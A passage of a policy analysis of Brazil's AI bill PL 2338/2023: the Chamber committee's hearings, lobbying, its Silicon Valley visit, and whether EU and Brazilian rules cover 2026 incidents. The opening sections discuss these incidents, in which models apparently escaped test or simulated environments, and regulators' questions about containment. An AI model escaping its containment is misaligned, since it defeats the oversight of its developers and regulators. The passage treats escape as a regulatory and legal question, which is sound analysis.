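*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily, but the Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said the Office's first requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The security questions include whether companies test models in environments the models cannot escape.

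As of 6 December, the Commission had not opened formal proceedings. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that it could do so in December or January. A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission was still assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies.

The AI Act excludes research and development done before a model reaches the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* traces this exclusion to Article 2, which sets the Act's scope, and Article 3, which defines a general-purpose model. Some lawyers argue that the exclusion covers both incidents because they happened during tests, but Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

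The text gives the second view some support. Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate risks that may come from a model's *development*, and Article 52 can require notification before training is finished. But these duties apply to providers of general-purpose models, and the definition excludes models that companies are still using only for research. The lawyers therefore seem to have the better argument about a model that has only been used for research. Their argument would be much weaker for models already on sale. Commission guidance also treats some internal uses as placing a model on the market, including use in processes that are essential to a product for other people.

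The exception for testing in real-world conditions may not help the Commission much. The Act defines such testing as temporarily testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulated environment. If a model reaches the real world by escaping from a simulation, nobody planned to test it there.

Brazil's exclusion is similar, and it expressly covers the testing of models before release. If an unreleased model escaped from a laboratory in São Paulo, the ANPD would have fewer arguments that its rules applied than the AI Office would, because the bill has no duty to mitigate systemic risks that arise during development and doesn't require notification during training. The ANPD could argue that the test became a real-world one when the model reached the internet, and the bill's lack of a definition of real-world testing might help its case. But a court could just as easily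 decide that real-world testing has to be deliberate.

If the model was already on the market, the exclusion would no longer protect the company, and the duty to report serious incidents could apply. A company with €10 billion in worldwide turnover could face a fine of up to €300 million in the EU, compared with up to R$50 million per violation in Brazil. Congress would probably need to add an exception for containment failures to Article 1 to let the ANPD investigate an escape from a closed test.

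## How has the Chamber committee approached duties on frontier model providers?

The committee has not yet taken a position. Its rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, was not known to have published a report or substitute text by early December 2026. In the last clear update, on 9 June, the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, said Ribeiro was still working on his draft, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana* (2026). The duties on general-purpose models in the current text therefore come from the Senate.

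The committee has heard a lot about general-purpose and generative AI in hearings and seminars and on a trip to Silicon Valley. Most of the discussion was about rights, copyright and competitiveness. The bill doesn't define "frontier models", a term for the most capable general-purpose models. The clearest request for duties on these models came from Anthropic, which makes them.

### A plan to vote in 2025

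The committee started work on 20 May 2025. Its leaders come from across the political spectrum. Canziani, the chair, belongs to the centrist PSD and Ribeiro to the centre-right PP. A blog post about the first meeting by the company Brownpipe lists the vice-chairs as Adriana Ventura of the free-market party Novo, Reginaldo Lopes of the governing PT and Gustavo Gayer of the PL, the party of former president Jair Bolsonaro.

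The committee was to have voted within seven months, according to its work plan (Câmara dos Deputados, *Comissão Especial destinada a proferir parecer ao PL 2338/2023 (Inteligência Artificial)*, 2025).

| Stage | Plan | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Public hearings | 10 June to 9 September 2025 | 10 June to 30 September 2025 |
| Regional and international seminars | September to November 2025 | Began on 10 October; the Fortaleza seminar was on 24 November |
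| Rapporteur's report | By 25 November 2025 | Unfinished on 9 June 2026 |
| Committee debate and vote | November and December 2025 | Postponed |

The plan included two hearings on generative AI, but their stated topics were training language models in Portuguese and using protected works as training data. Two other hearings covered fundamental rights and the potential risks of AI systems. None was specifically about the most capable models or how developers should test them.

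*Audiências públicas da Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* (Rodrigues, Novoa and Mendonça, 2025) analyses the eleven hearings that had outside speakers. It was written for Data Privacy Brasil, which had itself sent a speaker. Companies and business associations made up 33.1% of participants, government 27.7%, civil society 21.6% and academics 15%. The civil society figure includes the record industry and book publishers, which have money at stake in the copyright rules, so civil society groups without a commercial interest made up less than 21.6% of participants.

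The main topics were innovation, data centres, fundamental rights, copyright, digital sovereignty and governance. Rodrigues and colleagues mention systemic risks only in a list of tools that speakers discussed, alongside tools for reducing bias. They do not mention loss of control over AI or the use of AI to help build weapons. They group remarks by theme, so a speaker may have raised one of these in passing, but neither became a separate topic.

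### Engines and cars

Some speakers compared a foundation model (a large model that others build on) to an engine and a finished AI system to a car, and wanted separate rules for each. The comparison helps with dividing responsibility, because the maker of an engine cannot check the brakes of every car that uses it. It works less well for dangers that come from the model itself. If a model can help someone make a biological weapon, that danger exists in every product that gives people enough access to the model.

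At the hearing of 16 September, Jonathan Goudinho of IBM Brasil called the obligations on models in Articles 29 to 33 disproportionate, according to the summary Carneiro and Fernandes (2025) wrote for the committee in *Informação Técnica*. He objected that the obligations also cover free and open models, whatever the size of the developer and whether the purpose is commercial, educational or research, and argued that this could discourage people from creating such models. He acknowledged that the bill has simplified rules for open models and public-interest projects, but found them too generic and too dependent on later regulation.

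His criticism of the simplified rules is fair, because they contradict each other on open general-purpose models. But Article 30's long list of duties applies only where there is systemic risk, and a free model can cause as much harm as an expensive one.

Goudinho also worried about Article 25, which makes both developers and deployers responsible for the algorithmic impact assessment of a high-risk system. He gave the example of a company that offers a language model through an API. One customer might use it in a shop and another for medical diagnosis, and the customer controls the final risk. Goudinho would still require the model's developer to give customers what they need for a good assessment. Article 32 already contains a similar duty to cooperate, so the disagreement may be smaller than it sounds. He also asked for a "safe harbour", under which regulators would presume that companies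 following international technical standards comply with the law.

Ribeiro agreed that the definitions should be more precise and promised to review the text article by article. He wanted to replace "excessive risk" with "unacceptable risk" and to make clear what each company is responsible for, perhaps borrowing from consumer protection law. That law's liability rules can make several companies in a supply chain jointly responsible, so if he meant those rules, model developers could have more responsibility than IBM wants. Carneiro and Fernandes record no reply from him on Articles 29 to 33. Another deputy, Greyce Elias, warned that a rigid law could send AI developers to other countries.

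OpenAI made a similar argument about investment. In June 2025, Nicolas Andrade, its head of public policy for Latin America, said investment in training, offices and infrastructure would go to countries with favourable rules, according to Aos Fatos' *How Big Tech Lobbying Shaped Brazilian Lawmakers’ Positions on AI Rules* (2026). In a November statement, OpenAI (2025) asked for a balanced law that protects rights without stifling innovation. OpenAI did not specify in either statement which duties on general-purpose models it would keep or drop.

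The investment argument is fairly weak against those duties. A company that trains its model abroad would still have to follow them when it sells the model in Brazil, so it would gain little by moving the training. The argument is stronger against rules that raise the cost of building models in Brazil.

Direitos na Rede would keep the duties. Its representative at the Fortaleza seminar, André Lucas Fernandes, denied that the bill was too rigid and called it more flexible than the European model. Carneiro and Fernandes (2025), in another *Informação Técnica*, record him as saying that the duties were not excessive and that companies could meet them by documenting how they develop their systems. He also said that the central problem was how companies design AI, while Goudinho told the same seminar that regulation should depend on the risk of its use.

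Fernandes is right that most of Article 30 is about records, but that is also its main weakness.

### Requests for stronger rules

Some researchers and officials asked the committee to go further than the Senate. Virgílio Almeida, a computer scientist at the Federal University of Minas Gerais, wanted researchers to have access to samples of the training data behind language models used in Brazil, which he argued could help them find new risks. Article 30 requires only a summary of that data, and only from developers of models with systemic risk. Almeida also proposed a national reference centre to set protocols and limits for AI, though he wanted the law to focus on how AI is used.

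Batista, who spoke at the hearing of 8 July, proposes that developers give users a plain-language document listing a system's limits, known adverse effects and a contact for reporting incidents. Deployers would have to update the document if they modified the system. Another proposal defines an "adverse event" to include unexpected behaviour that reveals a risk, even if nobody is immediately harmed. This definition could be useful for general-purpose models, because a near miss may be the first sign of a dangerous ability. But Batista does not propose a separate duty on frontier developers, and the requirement to monitor such events applies to high-risk systems.

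Renan Gaya of the Ministry of Management asked for a compulsory but simplified preliminary assessment for all AI systems, with two years for the competent authority to write an official method. CGI.br had also criticised leaving the assessment voluntary for ordinary systems. The Senate text already requires developers of general-purpose models to make an assessment, so the official method would affect them more than the obligation. Making the assessment compulsory for all systems would leave the additional duties on general-purpose models in place.

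Gaya's second proposal could have stronger effects. He said the bill requires only the public sector to discontinue high-risk systems whose risks nobody can mitigate, and he wanted to extend that duty to every application. Private companies could then have to withdraw such systems, but a general-purpose model with systemic risk and no high-risk use could stay on sale.

Alexandre Freire, a board member of the telecoms regulator Anatel, was more cautious. He suggested a law of principles and guidelines, because detailed rules go out of date quickly, and opposed a single supervisory authority. Dora Kaufman, who studies the social effects of AI, agreed that no central agency could know enough about every sector. She wanted sector regulators to decide in their own fields and ministries to regulate the rest, with a coordinator that changes every two years.

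That arrangement makes sense for AI in hospitals or banks but would work badly for a general-purpose model, which might need attention from all of the regulators at once. A coordinator that changed every two years would also have trouble building up expert staff. Ribeiro told the speakers that a coordinator without power might be ineffective and that the law should make clear who is in charge, but he also raised the idea of rotating agencies through a council.

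Kaufman and Almeida objected to the bill's use of "AI agents" for developers, distributors and deployers, because in the industry the term usually means software that acts autonomously. Kaufman also asked for clearer distinctions between a model and a system, and between general and generative AI. Ribeiro acknowledged the problem with "AI agents", which had come up at earlier hearings. His review of the definitions could change which companies the general-purpose section covers, even if he doesn't change its list of duties.

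Bioni, Mendes and Almeida (2025) argued in the newspaper Folha de S.Paulo that Brazil should copy neither Europe nor Texas. Laura Schertel Mendes was rapporteur of the commission of jurists behind the original bill, and Bruno Bioni directs Data Privacy Brasil. Many speakers at the hearings also wanted a Brazilian approach, but they disagreed about whether it should mean stricter or looser rules for models.

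### The fight over training data

Copyright was one of the most heated disputes at the hearings. The cultural and publishing sectors wanted to keep the Senate's copyright chapter, including payment for works that AI companies use in training. Most technology companies replied that licensing so much material in advance was impractical. They preferred an electronic opt-out, such as robots.txt, a file that lists the parts of a website that automated programs should not collect. They also wanted any payment to depend on commercial use of a model's output, or to go through a collective scheme.

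Some experts wanted AI companies to keep a record of all the material they use in training, which would go well beyond the summary in Article 30. The record would make it easier for rights holders to prove that a company had used their work. It might also help safety researchers, although nobody seems to have proposed it for that reason.

Kaufman warned on 16 September that the copyright articles could kill generative AI in Brazil, and that this would also hurt creators, who use the tools heavily. Ribeiro was sympathetic, and worried that Brazil could cut itself off from the rest of the world and become only a consumer of AI. Vitor Lippi, another deputy on the committee, asked for a solution that protects culture without raising costs for developers. He later told Aos Fatos that Congress could address the issue in copyright law instead, or find a balance within the AI bill. Judging by these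 remarks, the companies may find the copyright chapter easier to change than the section on general-purpose models, which drew much less attention from deputies.

### A week in Silicon Valley

Ribeiro, Canziani and Ventura visited AI companies in California from 22 to 25 September 2025. Brazil's consulate in San Francisco reported on the meetings in a diplomatic telegram, *Comissão especial sobre IA. Visita ao vale do silício. Relato de reuniões* (Consbras São Francisco, 2025). The telegram contains the most direct discussion of frontier models in the available material on the committee's work.

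The delegation met Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and then heard a talk by Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford. Kaplan predicted that only two or three companies would survive the race to build artificial general intelligence. He did not think this would be a problem for countries without frontier models, and compared the situation to mobile phones, where Apple and Google control the operating systems. If he is right, Brazil's rules for frontier models would apply to very few companies, probably all of them foreign.

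At Anthropic, Michael Sellitto described the company's responsible scaling policy, which sets safeguards according to how dangerous a model's abilities could be. The company also described red teaming, or adversarial testing, by its own staff and outside experts. It said the risks it monitors include criminal misuse and the development of chemical and biological weapons, which it thought the law did not yet cover well.

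When the deputies asked what Brazil should do, Sellitto suggested that the law focus on gaps that existing regulators don't cover, since health, finance and data privacy already have their own regulators. Anthropic also stressed safeguards for frontier models and mandatory red teaming before commercial release. It would therefore narrow the bill in some areas and extend it for the most capable models. The Senate text requires developers of models with systemic risk to document their tests, but not to carry out red teaming.

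The consul-general, Ronaldo Costa Filho, found that OpenAI's internal policies were largely the same as Anthropic's. He thought Brazil could write such practices into law, including limits on harmful use, red teaming before release and the removal of users who try to get around safeguards. Companies would also have to notify the relevant public security bodies. He did not think this would keep these companies out of Brazil or hurt Brazilian start-ups that build on models meeting the standard.

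This argument is good but incomplete. A duty costs a company little if it already does what the duty requires, and a law would also bind competitors and stop a company from quietly dropping the practice. Anthropic has an interest in rules that match its own methods, but that does not make the rules bad. It would be harder to decide what counts as adequate red teaming and who checks the results. A Brazilian start-up that trains its own large model could also face significant costs, which the consul does not discuss.

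The deputies replied in general terms, saying that they wanted to balance innovation with reducing risks and did not want to harm Brazilian start-ups. The day before, they had visited the start-up Credo AI, where red teaming also came up, along with audits and the division of responsibility. According to the telegram, they found that meeting particularly useful for revising the bill. So the people writing the bill have heard the idea, but there is no sign yet that Ribeiro will adopt it.

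Neither the telegram nor the committee's summaries of the September hearing and the Fortaleza seminar mention loss of control over AI. All these meetings took place before the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents of summer 2026.

### Lobbying and delay

Aos Fatos, a Brazilian fact-checking outlet, used access records to count at least 83 visits to the Chamber by lobbyists for Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI between 20 May and October 2025. The lobbyists went to the offices of 15 committee members, among other places. On 30 September, Ventura received OpenAI's chief economist and argued at a hearing for fewer restrictions on AI in public security. Lippi met Andrade on 2 September, the day of his remarks on copyright and costs.

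Aos Fatos concludes that lobbying shaped the deputies' positions, but the records are much stronger evidence of access than of influence. Lippi says his meeting came after the hearing and that he had held his views for years, and Canziani denies that any meeting affected her views or the committee's work. The examples also concern policing, copyright and the cost of regulation, so they show little about what these deputies think of Article 30. But access was unequal, and a civil society representative told Aos Fatos that people like them could afford one visit while the companies came every week.

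Ribeiro did not release his report at the end of 2025 because there was too little political momentum for a vote, according to the news site Jota, as cited by Aos Fatos. Canziani then expected the committee to consider the text in the first half of 2026. In June, Motta ruled out a vote that week and made any vote conditional on agreement with the Senate. *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (Lins, 2026) also reports that the bill's progress depended on talks between the two houses.

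Negotiating with the Senate first is practical because the Senate could reject the Chamber's changes. But the wait also gives senators influence over the Chamber's version before deputies have debated it in public. According to reports in July, the vote would not take place until after the October elections. In Fortaleza, Fernandes had asked for a quick vote to avoid lobbying in an election year.

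Ribeiro was still speaking publicly about the digital economy during the campaign. PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026), published on 25 August, quotes him warning that Brazil cannot miss this opportunity. Sobreira (2026), in *Relator do PL da IA pede prioridade para projeto que incentiva investimentos*, reports that he ruled out adding incentives for data centres to the AI bill and asked Congress to prioritise a separate bill on them. Direitos na Rede had opposed including the incentives in the AI bill, arguing that they would deepen Brazil's dependence on foreign technology.

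### Two other bills

In June 2026 the Chamber's Science, Technology and Innovation Committee approved a separate bill on the rights of AI consumers, which is easy to confuse with PL 2338/2023. The consumer bill covers transparency, human review of automated decisions, deletion of data and audits against algorithmic discrimination, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026). Some of this overlaps with PL 2338/2023, but the vote was in a different committee and did not advance that bill.

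The Chamber passed a separate digital markets bill, PL 4.675/2025, in December 2026. It would put duties on digital platforms of "systemic relevance", much like the EU's Digital Markets Act, which limits the power of the largest platforms. When the deputies visited Apple, the company had no objection to the AI bill but worried that the digital markets bill could force it to open its products to competitors. "Systemic relevance" refers to a platform's place in the market, while "systemic risk" in the AI bill refers to harm to fundamental rights, so a company with a dangerous model could have too few customers for the digital markets rules to apply.
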